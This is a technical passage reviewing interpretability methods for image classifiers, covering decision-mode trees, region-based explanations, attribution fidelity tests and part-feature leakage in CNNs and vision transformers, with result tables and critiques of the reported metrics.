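Dai (2020), in *What do CNN neurons learn*, builds a tree that looks much more like that of Zhang and colleagues. It also starts with one leaf per image of a category and merges upwards. At each step, the algorithm joins the two nodes whose feature maps have the highest cosine similarity and gives the new node the average of their maps. It then finds the "critical filter", the one that contributes most to the two nodes' similarity, assigns it to the new node and excludes it from later steps. Dai calls this filter clustering, although the algorithm merges images rather than filters.

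In Dai's example, the tree for horses runs from general features near the root, such as the presence of a head or torso, to details such as the mane and the direction the horse is standing. A person has to infer these meanings from the images, and Dai doesn't test the tree quantitatively.

Dai's tree depends only on activations and ignores the weights that turn them into a score, which is its main weakness for explaining predictions. If most photographs of horses show grass, a grass filter could make them look alike and become critical high up in the tree, even if the network gave grass no weight in recognising horses. Dai leaves for future work the question of how much each filter contributes. The tree of Zhang and colleagues addresses that question, but it requires specially trained filters, whereas Dai used the ordinary filters of a ResNet18.

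### Trees of image regions

A tree can also divide up a single image. xAiTrees, the method in *Reasoning with trees* (Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2024), builds such a tree by merging pixels into small regions and those into larger ones. The merging can follow visible edges, which suits human viewers, or a map of the pixels that influence the network. The method then hides each region and records how the network's output changes. It looks for regions whose effect stands out from that of their neighbours in the tree, and passes importance down from large regions to the smaller ones inside them, so a dog's eyes inherit importance from the dog's face but the eyes of a person in the same picture don't.

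To test the explanations, the researchers masked the regions that each method had picked out and counted how often the predicted class changed. They also tested masking everything except those regions. A good explanation should lead to many changes in the first test and few in the second. The table shows the percentage of images whose predicted class changed for their best-performing version and for LIME, a widely used method that also works with regions.

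| Test and method | Cats and dogs, VGG-16 | Cats and dogs, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important regions masked, xAiTrees | 63 | 55 | 49 | 41 |
| Important regions masked, LIME | 7 | 7 | 31 | 29 |
| Everything else masked, xAiTrees | 4 | 18 | 24 | 32 |
| Everything else masked, LIME | 16 | 30 | 25 | 30 |

The advantage is large for the photographs of cats and dogs but smaller for the tiny images of CIFAR-10, where it disappears when everything else is masked. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM changed the class more often than xAiTrees (47% against 41%), but only by covering nearly the whole image. xAiTrees may also benefit from masking a larger area. For VGG-16 on cats and dogs, each pixel it masked had only about a fifth as much effect as a pixel masked by a plain occlusion method, so some of the 63% probably comes from hiding more of the picture.

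Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues also trained three networks on deliberately biased data. In one dataset every cat was on a cushion, in another every dog appeared with a grid, and in the third every cat appeared with a person. They showed 34 people explanations from ten methods and asked what the highlighted areas referred to. With the most successful version of xAiTrees overall, 19% of the participants named the cushions, 47% the grids and 36% the people, compared with 15%, 44% and 35% for the best older method. These differences amount to about one person each. The version that people understood best was much weaker in the masking test, where it changed VGG-16's predicted class for only 16% of the cat and dog images.

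These region trees work with an ordinary ResNet and need no special training or named filters. But like heat maps, they explain one image at a time and leave the interpretation to the viewer.

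## Testing whether the tree describes the network

A decision mode simplifies the network in several ways. It replaces a filter's 196 weights with one, applies the same weights to a whole group of images, and drops some of the filters. Zhang and colleagues ran four tests to measure how much the tree loses:

- They removed all the filters of a part and compared the fall in the network's score with the contribution the tree had estimated for that part.
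- They compared the tree's estimate for each filter with the contribution they calculated from the image's own gradient.
- They classified images using the tree's scores instead of the network's.
- They measured how far the tree's scores were from the network's.

### Design and results

Each network had to distinguish one kind of animal from random images, and each got its own tree. Zhang and colleagues used all four network designs on VOC Part and CUB200-2011, but only VGG-16 on the 30 categories of ILSVRC, for a total of nine combinations of design and dataset.

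The researchers tested one layer of the tree at a time. To test the tenth layer, for example, they deleted every node between that layer and the root and attached the tenth-layer nodes directly to the root. Each image then got its weights and its score from the node that suited it best.

The table shows the results for VGG-16 on the CUB200-2011 birds. Overlap measures how closely the tree's filter contributions match the gradient-based ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Score error is the average difference between the tree's score and the network's, as a fraction of the range of scores over all training images.

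| Layer of the tree | Nodes | Overlap | Accuracy (%) | Score error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network itself | – | – | 96.5 | – |
| 2nd | 5 | 0.21 | 91.5 | 0.075 |
| 5th | 32 | 0.26 | 92.2 | 0.099 |
| 10th | 64 | 0.28 | 88.3 | 0.101 |
| 50th | 230 | 0.33 | 88.6 | 0.087 |
| 100th | 430 | 0.37 | 88.9 | 0.083 |
| Leaves | one per image | 1.00 | 85.3 | 0.00 |

No layer is best on every measure. As depth increases, overlap rises, accuracy mostly falls, and the score error rises and then falls. Zhang and colleagues write that finer modes usually had lower errors, but the tenth layer had a larger score error than the second in six of the nine combinations. They don't explain this discrepancy. Perhaps images in the middle of the tree often take their score from a node that has similar weights but was fitted to a different group.

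The next table compares all nine combinations.

| Network and dataset | Overlap, 2nd layer | Overlap, 100th layer | Accuracy, network (%) | Accuracy, 2nd layer (%) | Accuracy, leaves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ILSVRC | 0.23 | 0.65 | 96.7 | 94.4 | 87.8 |
| VGG-16, VOC Part | 0.22 | 0.67 | 95.4 | 94.2 | 88.2 |
| VGG-16, CUB200-2011 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 96.5 | 91.5 | 85.3 |
| VGG-M, VOC Part | 0.35 | 0.78 | 94.2 | 95.7 | 90.8 |
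| VGG-M, CUB200-2011 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 96.0 | 97.2 | 93.5 |
| VGG-S, VOC Part | 0.33 | 0.80 | 95.5 | 92.7 | 86.1 |
| VGG-S, CUB200-2011 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 88.8 |
| AlexNet, VOC Part | 0.37 | 0.82 | 93.9 | 90.7 | 84.1 |
| AlexNet, CUB200-2011 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 95.4 | 94.9 | 90.0 |

Zhang and colleagues report the removal test only for CUB200-2011 and don't name the network design. The second layer's error, as a fraction of the average score, was 0.028 for the breast, 0.013 for the nape, 0.005 for the tail and 0.004 for the forehead, and it averaged 0.013. In the hundredth layer the average was 0.009, mostly because the error for the breast had fallen to 0.019.

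### Short explanations and accurate ones

The second layer of the bird tree has five modes, few enough to study, but the overlap at that layer is only 0.21. At the hundredth layer, it rises to 0.37 for birds and 0.67 for the animals in VOC Part, whose trees have about 360 nodes at that depth. The bird tree probably gains less because each of its nodes has to cover more of the 11,800 photographs.

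Zhang and colleagues call the tree an approximate explanation for two reasons. The filters represent parts only roughly and may respond to unrelated things in a few difficult images, and the modes leave out filters that matter little. Going deeper into the tree helps only with the second problem, because a leaf uses every filter but is still affected by the filters' mistakes.

A tree that does the classifying itself, like Frosst and Hinton's, avoids this trade-off. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* introduces the ProtoTree, in which each node checks whether the image contains a learned part, such as a red throat. In a tree that sorted birds into 200 species, a path had only 8 such parts after pruning, and the pruning did not reduce accuracy. However, competitive accuracy required an ensemble of five trees, so a full explanation of the ensemble's answer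 includes five paths, or about 40 parts.

### Why the leaves classify worst

A leaf reproduces the score of its own bird image exactly but can be badly wrong about an image without a bird. Suppose a bird image scores 10 points, 3 from the filters and 7 from the constant b. Its leaf would still give about 7 points to a photograph of a car that activates hardly any of the filters. Every leaf comes from a bird image, so the tree can only score the car with a formula made for a bird.

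The coarser modes also have constants fitted only to birds. But the algorithm chooses merges partly by how well the resulting modes separate birds from other images, and the leaves are not selected this way. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that their method looks for modes common to one category and ignores random images. Zhang and Zhu write in their survey that the tree is "not designed for classification".

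Accuracy is weak evidence for or against the tree as a description of the network, because it compares the tree with the true labels instead of the network's outputs. For VGG-16 on birds, the network is wrong about 3.5% of images and the tree's second layer about 8.5%. They disagree on at least 5% of images if the tree repeats all the network's mistakes, and on as many as 12% if it repeats none. For VGG-M on birds, the second layer is more accurate than the network (97.2% against 96.0%), so it misrepresents the network's output on at least 1.2% of images.

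Other researchers measure the agreement directly. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) defines fidelity by treating the network's predictions as the correct answers. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) does the same for decision trees that imitate CNNs for text. All the trees had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) above 0.80 on held-out test sets, and they matched well-trained networks more closely than poor ones.

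### How good is an overlap of 0.21?

For one filter, the overlap is the smaller of two contributions divided by the larger:

$$
\frac{\min(\hat\rho^{(d)},|t^{(d)}|)}{\max(\hat\rho^{(d)},|t^{(d)}|)},\qquad t^{(d)}=\mathbf{g}^{(d)}\mathbf{x}^{(d)}
$$

Here t is the filter's contribution according to the image's own gradient, and ρ̂ is the size of the tree's estimate, or zero if the estimate has the wrong sign. Zhang and colleagues call the measure an intersection over union, but they give the formula for a single filter and don't say how they combine the results for 512 filters.

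The choice of method can matter a great deal. Bird D from the previous section has head, wing and feet filters. The mode for the standing birds estimates their contributions at 0.675, 0 and 0.39, while D's own gradient gives 0.648, 0.06 and 0.396. The ratios are 0.96, 0 and 0.98, which average 0.65. Dividing the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones gives 1.038/1.131, or 0.92. Omitting the wing filter, which contributes little, lowers the overlap by a third when the ratios are averaged but very little when the sums are divided.

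An overlap of 0.21 could therefore mean that the modes drop many unimportant filters, which is what Zhang and colleagues intended. It could also mean that the estimates for important filters are badly wrong. Knowing how many filters each mode keeps would help distinguish the two, but Zhang and colleagues don't report this number.

Two unrelated lists of weights can score as well as the second layer of the VGG-16 trees, which scored between 0.21 and 0.23. If both lists come independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, half the pairs have opposite signs and score 0, and the other half average 0.44, so the overall average is 0.22. (Summing first gives 0.24.) The published figures are therefore hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the overlap after shuffling each mode's weights. The modes may still be better than chance, because real weights needn't follow a bell curve, and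 a mode that estimated just over a fifth of the filters perfectly and dropped the rest would also average 0.22.

The score error has the same problem. Suppose scores run from −10 to 10 over all images, and the birds' scores are spread evenly between 5 and 10. A guess of 7.5 for every bird would be off by 1.25 points on average, which is a score error of 0.06. The published errors for the second layer lie between 0.036 and 0.075, so they may not be much lower than the error from this constant guess.

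The leaves' perfect results are uninformative because the test compares each image's gradient with itself. Zhang and colleagues averaged the overlap and the score error over the positive training images, and each of these has its own leaf, whose weights are that image's gradient. A new image has to use another bird's leaf. Bird D, for example, ends up at bird B's leaf, where its overlap would be 0.81 or 0.94, depending on how one combines the filters.

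### Gradients as a reference

Above the leaves, the overlap shows how well a mode preserves the gradients of individual images, but not whether gradient times activation measures what a filter contributes to the prediction. In the tiny network of the previous section, gradient times activation attributed 6 of 9 points to the head, yet removing the head lowered the score by only 1.

Researchers who study language models have measured how large this gap can be. In activation patching, they replace the activation of one component and record the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates that change with less computation by multiplying the gradient by the change in the activation. If the replacement is zero, the estimated loss is the activation times the gradient, which is the quantity the tree uses.

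Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimated effects with true effects for 14 pairings of a language model and a task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In one example from GPT-2, a component ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. The errors came mainly from nonlinear steps later in the network, so looking at the component alone would not have revealed them.

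*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a weak correlation between estimates and true effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects overall. *AtP* (2024) explains that an estimate can miss an important component. If the component raises the output by one route and lowers it by another, the two effects can cancel in the gradient. When the tiny network processed the feet photograph, both hidden units were on, so the head's two routes, worth +2 and −5, added up to its weight of −3. If the routes had been worth +5 and −5, the head's contribution would have been zero, even though a larger change could still have switched off only one route.

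These results don't carry over directly to a VGG network. The errors could be smaller there, because only three fully connected layers follow the top filters, while most components of a language model have many layers of attention after them. But removing every head filter at once is a large change, and it is likely to switch many hidden units on or off.

Zhang and Wang correct the estimates using second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes. This doesn't help with ReLU layers, because the gradient is constant until a unit switches on or off, and then it jumps. Averaging the gradient as the activation is reduced to zero works. In the head photograph, the gradient is 2 while the head activation falls from 3 to 1, and −3 while it falls from 1 to 0. The estimated fall in the score is therefore 2 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 1 point, which matches the true fall.

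Removing the filters and measuring the result directly would be even simpler. Attribution patching is useful because a large language model has too many components to replace one by one. Removing the filters for each of four bird parts takes only four extra passes through the fully connected layers per photograph, and even testing 512 filters separately would be manageable.

A better attribution method may not supply the reference either. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method depends on assumptions, including what it compares the prediction with, and that gradient-based scores measure causal effects only under conditions that rarely hold. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A different method could therefore have given the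 same tree a quite different overlap.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes a test with a known answer, using 100 pairs of inputs that differ by one deliberate edit. When the edit removed something, several attribution methods, including gradient-based ones, identified the affected features hardly better than guessing (an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance). When the edit inserted something, the best methods reached 0.79. The test signal had the expected sign in only 77% of the removal pairs, so the test may be partly responsible for the poor results on removals.

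### What the removal test can show

The removal test is the only one of the four that checks part contributions against something other than the gradients. Zhang and colleagues set a part's filters to zero, ran the rest of the network and took the fall in the score, ρ*, as the part's true contribution. They define the error as

$$
\frac{E_I[\hat\varrho-\varrho^*]}{E_I[y]}
$$

where ϱ̂ is the tree's estimate, y is the network's score, and both averages run over images. As printed, the formula lets errors cancel. If the tree overestimates the head by 3 points in one photograph and underestimates it by 3 in the next, the error is zero, even though both explanations are wrong. All the published values are positive, which suggests that the calculation may have included an absolute value. If it used the absolute value of the average, the cancellation remains. If it averaged the absolute differences,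 0.013 is a much better result.

The size of the error is also hard to judge because the formula divides by the whole score. An error of 0.004 for the forehead is 2% of the forehead's true contribution if it contributes 20% of the score, but 40% if it contributes 1%. Zhang and colleagues don't report the true contributions.

They also leave out the leaves, which is unfortunate because here the leaves would not be perfect by construction. A leaf uses the image's own gradient, with no averaging over groups, so its error would measure how much gradient times activation differs from the effect of removal. The average of 0.009 in the hundredth layer suggests that this difference is small, unless errors cancelled out in the average.

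Setting activations to zero can favour some explanations over others. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) examines tests that delete the most important pixels of an image first and measure how quickly the score falls. It proves that for a linear model, replacing pixels with zeros makes gradient times input one of the best possible methods, while adding random noise makes the plain gradient best. In its comparison of more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50, the ranking changed considerably depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. The fully connected layers behave like a linear model until a hidden unit switches on or off, so setting activations to zero probably favours the tree's contributions more than other replacements would.

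Picard and colleagues also found that replacements that remove information well tend to produce images unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the input is unusual. This problem is less serious when testing the tree than when deleting pixels, since an interpretable filter learns to stay inactive when its part is absent, and inactive head filters were therefore common during training. But they were rarely inactive while the breast and tail filters fired strongly. A fairer test could replace the head filters' maps with maps from photographs in which the bird's head is hidden. Even then, the remaining filters might carry some information about the head.

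None of the four tests involves people. Zhang and colleagues motivate their work with decisions such as planning surgery, where users want a recommendation's reasons expressed in numbers, but they report no study of users. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues, and Pardyl and colleagues, tested whether people could understand their explanations. Nobody has shown that studying the five bird modes helps a person predict when the network will make a mistake.

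### A checklist for judging such a tree

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions in general. For a tree of decision modes, four questions matter most.

1. Which depth? The test results should come from the same layer as the explanations. If users see pie charts from the second layer, the leaves' overlap of 1.00 is irrelevant to them.
2. Which overlap? The answer should include how the calculation combines filters, how many filters each mode keeps, and what overlap the same modes reach with shuffled weights. A single mode for all images is another useful baseline, because it shows whether the tree was worth building.
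3. Which removal test? Researchers should name the replacement for the removed activations and try at least one other. They should average absolute errors and compare them with the part's own effect. Removing the same number of randomly chosen filters shows how much of the fall in the score is specific to the part.
4. Which held-out images? They should be new to both the network and the tree, and include images without the animal. On these images, the most direct figure is how often the tree and the network give the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

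## Whether features at a part carry only that part's information

Every part contribution assumes that an activation located at a part, such as the head, encodes that part. The four tests of the tree don't check this assumption. Zhang and colleagues name a filter after the part where it fires and credit that part with everything the filter adds to the score. If a filter fires at the legs but some of its activation comes from the beak, the beak's contribution is wrongly credited to the legs.

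In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) use the term "intra-object leakage" for when the features computed at one part of an object contain information about its other parts. In their example, a network learns from photographs of birds whose beak and leg colours are correlated, and mixes the two in its features.

Suppose a leg filter has an activation of 10, with 6 coming from the pixels of the legs and 4 from an orange beak. The matrix of filter names assigns all 10 to the legs. Removing the filter takes away all 10, so a removal test would give the same wrong figure.

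### How the beak gets into the leg features

In VGG-16, each activation in the top convolutional layer depends on a 196×196-pixel square of the 224×224 image. Zhang and colleagues add another convolutional layer above it. If its filters are 3×3, the square grows to 228×228 pixels, so an activation in the middle of the map can depend on every pixel in the image, although pixels near the centre of the square usually matter most.

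Training can also lead filters to use distant pixels, because these can improve classification and the classification loss doesn't penalize using them. Legs are thin and often hidden, so if orange beaks nearly always come with orange legs, a leg filter that also uses pixels from the beak will be more reliable.

The filter loss and the mask layer don't prevent this leakage either. Both act on the feature map after the convolutions have mixed the pixels, so they control where a filter fires but not which pixels make it fire. The part interpretability and location instability metrics also measure only where a filter fires. Zhang and colleagues even rely on some leakage, since a filter can distinguish the left eye from the right only by using information from the surrounding area.

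### Part specificity, and why a low value proves little

Aniraj and colleagues measured leakage in vision transformers with linear probes. A linear probe is a single linear layer trained to predict a property from the features of a network whose weights stay fixed. If it succeeds, the features contain information about the property.

They used PDiscoFormer, a program that divides objects into parts without part labels, to find the parts in each image. For every part, they extracted one feature vector per image and trained a probe to predict the attributes of all the parts. The probe for the head therefore had to predict wing colour as well as beak shape. Part specificity compares the probes of the right and wrong parts:

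$$
\text{PS}_g=\frac{1}{|K_g^+|}\sum_{k\in K_g^+}\text{mAP}_g^k-\frac{1}{|K_g^-|}\sum_{k\in K_g^-}\text{mAP}_g^k
$$

Here g is an annotated part, such as the wing. K⁺ contains the discovered parts that match it, and K⁻ contains the others. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a probe ranks images that have an attribute above images that don't, and a perfect score is 1. The final score is the average over all annotated parts.

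A low part-specificity score could mean that the network mixes information from different parts, but it could also mean that the parts are correlated in the world. If birds had orange legs exactly when they had orange beaks, features computed from the head alone would predict orange legs perfectly, and part specificity for that attribute would be zero even if no information leaked between parts.

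### Late and early masking

To separate the two explanations, Aniraj and colleagues measured part specificity with late and early masking. With late masking, the transformer processes the whole image, and the part mask then selects the tokens to average. With early masking, the mask applies inside every layer, so a part's tokens can exchange information only with each other and with that part's summary token. The head's features, for example, can't include information from the leg tokens. The correlations between real beaks and legs are the same in both cases, so a higher score with early masking suggests leakage.

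The term late masking comes from *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023), where four of the same researchers used the technique to remove the background. Zhang and colleagues' mask layer is also a late mask.

The table shows part specificity for four of the models, on the CUB birds and on CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 photos of celebrities' faces. MAE is a transformer that learned by filling in hidden patches of images.

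| Model | CUB, late | CUB, early | CelebA, late | CelebA, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

With DINOv3 and late masking, features from a bird part predicted that part's attributes only 1.9 points better than features from other parts did. Early masking raised the difference to 7.0 points for birds, and from 3.6 to 26.6 points for faces.

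All seven models that Aniraj and colleagues tested with both early and late masking scored higher with early masking on both datasets. They describe the increase on CUB as about threefold, but only DINOv3 improved that much, and the other increases range from 1.2 to 2.5 times. The highest late-masking scores, 0.047 on CUB and 0.094 on CelebA, came from SelfPatch and SAM, which have no early-masking results. Both scores are well below DINOv3's early-masking scores.

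Late masking alone gives similar results for birds and faces. Early masking shows that correlation between parts explains far more of the low score for birds than for faces. Aniraj and colleagues suggest that this is because the colours of a bird's head and wing often go together, whereas wearing a hat has little to do with smiling.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Late masking averages the patch tokens, while early masking appears to use the summary token, so the two conditions differ in more than the masking. Part specificity also can't detect leakage between perfectly correlated attributes, because every part predicts them equally well whether or not there is leakage.

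### The chest X-ray result

Part specificity can only be measured for attributes that always belong to the same part. In a chest X-ray, a fracture can be in any bone, so Aniraj and colleagues used a different measure for the CheXpert dataset. They found the part whose probe gave the highest score for a finding and checked whether it overlapped the region radiologists had outlined. The measure, called most predictive part overlap, is the share of images with the finding in which the two regions overlap.

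For RAD-DINO, a transformer trained on chest X-rays, this share was 0.53 with late masking and 0.62 with early masking. For DINOv3, it improved from 0.49 to 0.57. Aniraj and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a disease from a chest drain instead of the affected tissue, which would be a serious fault in a diagnostic tool.

More than half of RAD-DINO's improvement comes from one of the ten findings, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), which rose from 0.40 to 0.90. All the published values for pneumothorax are multiples of 0.1, which suggests they come from about ten images. The average for the other nine findings rose only from 0.54 to 0.59. Large parts score well easily because any contact between the regions counts, so an overlap of 0.53 is hard to judge without a chance baseline. Part size doesn't explain the improvement, since both conditions used the same masks.

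### A second network for isolated parts

As a remedy, Aniraj and colleagues built a two-stage model. A frozen transformer takes the whole image as input and divides it into parts. A second transformer, which is trained, then processes each part separately and predicts the attributes.

The masks between the stages can be hard, assigning each patch to exactly one part, or soft, assigning each patch to several parts to different degrees. Soft masks let information leak through, which hard masks prevent. But hard masks give the first stage little training signal for enlarging a part, because the second stage never receives the patches outside that part. The best version used hard masks to compute predictions and the gradients of soft masks to train.

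On CheXpert, this version reached an overlap of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for a model with only the first stage. (These models were trained to find parts and predict attributes together, so the 0.58 isn't comparable with the probe's 0.53.) Part specificity rose from 0.035 to 0.056 on CUB and from 0.017 to 0.167 on CelebA.

Isolation is probably not the main reason for the gain on CheXpert. The version that used hard masks throughout isolates parts just as strictly, but its overlap was only 0.56, slightly below the single-stage model's. Aniraj and colleagues report that both of these models often concentrated on the left lung, while the best version found parts that covered both lungs. Larger parts are more likely to touch the radiologists' outline, regardless of what information their features carry.

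The second stage roughly doubles the computation, from 17.2 to 37.8 billion operations per image, and cuts speed from 310 to 143 images per second. Predictions from isolated parts are also less accurate. Mean average precision fell from 34.7% to 34.2% on CUB and from 72.0% to 63.5% on CelebA. On CheXpert, AUROC, another ranking measure, fell from 87.6% to 81.0%.

Adding the two stages' scores raised all three results above those of the single-stage model, to 36.3%, 73.9% and 88.4%. Aniraj and colleagues conclude that users needn't choose between accuracy and interpretability. But the combined score includes the first stage's score, which uses the whole image, so an explanation based on isolated parts covers only the second stage's score.

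### Isolated part graphs

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested how much existing part-based transformers depend on leakage. They took each region that a classifier uses in its explanations and encoded it from its own patches alone, first with the original weights and then after retraining the last layers. The table gives percentage accuracy on CUB. ProtoPNet and ProtoViT compare regions with learned examples of parts, called prototypes, and SOP already processes groups of features separately. IsoPartFormer is the researchers' own model.

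| Classifier | Whole image | Isolated, original weights | Isolated, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6 | – | 91.9 |

The third column exaggerates the dependence on leakage, because these networks had never processed isolated parts. PDiscoFormer lost 33 points and recovered 29 with retraining, so most of its loss came from the unfamiliar input. ProtoPNet stayed 29 points below its original accuracy, which is better evidence that its regions don't contain enough information by themselves. ProtoViT's result depends partly on its choice of regions, since it reached 44.8% with IsoPartFormer's parts.

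IsoPartFormer divides the object into six parts without using part annotations. Each part passes through the transformer separately, with its patch positions measured from the part's centre. The parts form a graph with an edge between each of the 15 pairs. To compute an edge, the model lets the features of two parts interact in the last few layers, without changing the features of either part. It compares every part and pair with prototypes for each class, and the class score is exactly the sum of the results.

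If beak and leg colour are informative together, the graph can assign that evidence to the beak–leg pair. A user can see that the network used both, and each part's separate contribution does not depend on the other part's pixels. However, the division into parts uses features of the whole image, so distant pixels may still affect where a part's boundary lies.

Tomczyk and colleagues also replaced the pixels of every part of an image except one with the mean colour, blur or noise. The evidence that the earlier part- and prototype-based classifiers assigned to the remaining part changed by 8% to 52%. IsoPartFormer's evidence didn't change, but when the researchers allowed full attention between the parts, it changed by 20% with the mean colour. IsoPartFormer's estimates of the parts' contributions also matched the effects of removing parts much better, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared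 with at most 0.34 for the other classifiers.

Isolating parts lowered IsoPartFormer's accuracy on birds, aircraft and cars by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points compared with the same model using full attention, for two sizes of transformer. ProtoPNet and ProtoViT lost much more accuracy, even after being retrained with isolated parts, but IsoPartFormer was built to work with isolated parts.

### Evidence from convolutional networks

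All of these measurements come from vision transformers. A convolution moves information only a short distance at each layer, so leakage could be weaker in a CNN.

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested versions of ProtoPNet built on CNNs. They took the box that the network highlights for its most active prototype on a bird and searched for small pixel changes outside it that would reduce the prototype's activation. The activation fell by 23.7% on average with ResNet-34 and by 7.0% with VGG-16. They suggest that VGG's narrower receptive field explains the difference.

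Depth is another possible explanation, since ResNet-34 has about twice as many layers. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that predict named attributes, or concepts, before the class. On synthetic images of squares and triangles, deeper CNNs were more sensitive to adversarial changes outside the relevant shape, even when the receptive field stayed the same size. The shapes varied independently, so correlation between them can't have caused this.

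The effects of harmful changes are possible but not typical. In the seven-layer network on synthetic images, such changes could shift a concept prediction by the full range of 1.0, but covering an unrelated shape shifted it by only 0.05.

On CUB, Raman and colleagues covered one bird part at a time. Covering the part an attribute belongs to changed the prediction for that attribute by an average of 0.113, compared with 0.107 for covering an unrelated part. Filling the covered area with the mean colour instead of black gave similar results. The network could apparently infer a tail's colour from the head and body, but the experiment measured the final prediction for the whole image, not an activation located at the tail.

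Neither study used filters trained with the filter loss. The VGG-16 result is the closest and suggests moderate leakage, but it includes leakage from background pixels as well as from other parts. Sacha and colleagues also reduced the effect during training by covering random rectangles of the images and penalising the network when a prototype's map changed after they hid everything outside its active region. This cut the fall in activation for ResNet-34 from 23.7% to 1.7%, with no loss of accuracy on unmodified images. A similar penalty might work for interpretable filters.

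### A test for an interpretable filter

Anyone with a trained network and a few dozen annotated images can test a filter directly. Covering pixels is the nearest equivalent to early masking, because a CNN can't drop pixels from its input the way a transformer can drop patches. The test for a filter named "legs" works as follows.

1. Run the original image and record the filter's strongest activation and its position, before the mask layer.
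2. Cover every part except the legs with the mean colour of the training images. Leave the background visible.
3. Run the covered image and read the activation at the same position. The new maximum may be somewhere else.
4. Divide the sum of the absolute changes over all images by the sum of the original activations.

VOC Part has outlines that show which pixels to cover. CUB has only landmarks, but Raman and colleagues used a workable rule of covering each pixel within 0.3 image widths of a part's landmark, unless it is closer to another part's landmark.

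Covering pixels also creates artificial edges, so a control should cover an equal area of background. Another run should cover only the legs. For the filter with an activation of 10, the results might look like this.

| Covered area | Activation at the legs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| Background of equal area | 9.5 |
| Every part except the legs | 6 |
| Legs only | 4 |

Covering the other parts lowers the activation by 4, and the control suggests that the covering itself causes about 0.5 of this. The activation is still 4 without the legs, which is further evidence that the filter uses something besides them. Repeating the test with blur or noise would show whether the result depends on the mean colour.

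Covering a beak leaves the legs unchanged, so correlations between parts in the world don't confound this test as they do part specificity. Recolouring only the beak would test the original example more precisely. If turning an orange beak grey lowers the activation at the legs, the leg filter's output depends partly on beak colour.

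## Features that are active only in some images

Every image in the last test showed legs that the leg filter could respond to. In real photographs, a bird's head may be tucked under its wing, and its wings may affect the score only when it is flying. A filter may also respond to a cat's face in one photograph and the back of a cat's head in another. An explanation can therefore attribute the score to a part that isn't visible, omit a part that was decisive, or use the same name for two different things.

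### Contributions from parts that are out of view

The filter loss has a dummy location for images that don't show the part, but in training Zhang and colleagues use it only for images of other categories. An image of the filter's own category therefore always gets the template centred on the strongest unit, even when the part isn't visible.

Suppose a head filter's strongest response is usually 10, but in a photograph of a bird with its head hidden, it is only 1, at the shoulder. Training treats the shoulder as the position of the head. If the map fits the template for that position better than it fits the templates on average, the correction strengthens the response at the shoulder. The filter could therefore learn to respond to something else whenever the head is out of view.

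The mask layer has the same problem because it keeps the strongest unit in every image. The activation of 1 at the shoulder therefore reaches the fully connected layers. If the filter's weight is the same as usual, the explanation assigns the head a tenth of its usual contribution, although the image shows no head.

Zhang and colleagues compared peaks between categories, which gives some idea of how strong these stray responses are. For networks trained on the six VOC Part animals, the table shows the average peak on other categories as a percentage of the average peak on a filter's own category. All the networks have the mask layer, and the table covers both those with separate yes-or-no answers and those with the softmax loss.

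| Network | Yes-or-no, mask only | Yes-or-no, mask and loss | Softmax, mask only | Softmax, mask and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-M | 34 | 7 | 23 | 18 |
| VGG-S | 43 | 33 | 20 | 16 |
| VGG-16 | 32 | 9 | 9 | 5 |

The filter loss reduces the leftover activation in every network, but in the yes-or-no VGG-S it is still a third of the normal peak. These figures are only a rough guide to how filters respond when a part is hidden. A filter for birds' heads may respond to a cat because cats have heads too, which would raise the figure. But the loss penalises all activation on photographs of cats and not on photographs of birds with hidden heads, which could make the figure too low.

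The averages also don't distinguish a filter that always fires weakly from one that is usually inactive and occasionally fires at full strength. Misleading peaks seem to be common. When Zhang and colleagues used single filters of the interpretable VGG-16 to recognise birds, the average filter was wrong for nearly a fifth of the images. They also show photographs that the network mistook for the target animal and mark the regions that filters wrongly detected as parts, but they don't count these errors.

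A simple safeguard is to compare a filter's peak with its peaks on images that don't contain the animal. If the peak doesn't exceed, say, 95% of those peaks, the explanation could list the filter's contribution under "part not detected". The contribution should still count towards the total, because the activation affected the score.

### Parts that matter only in some poses

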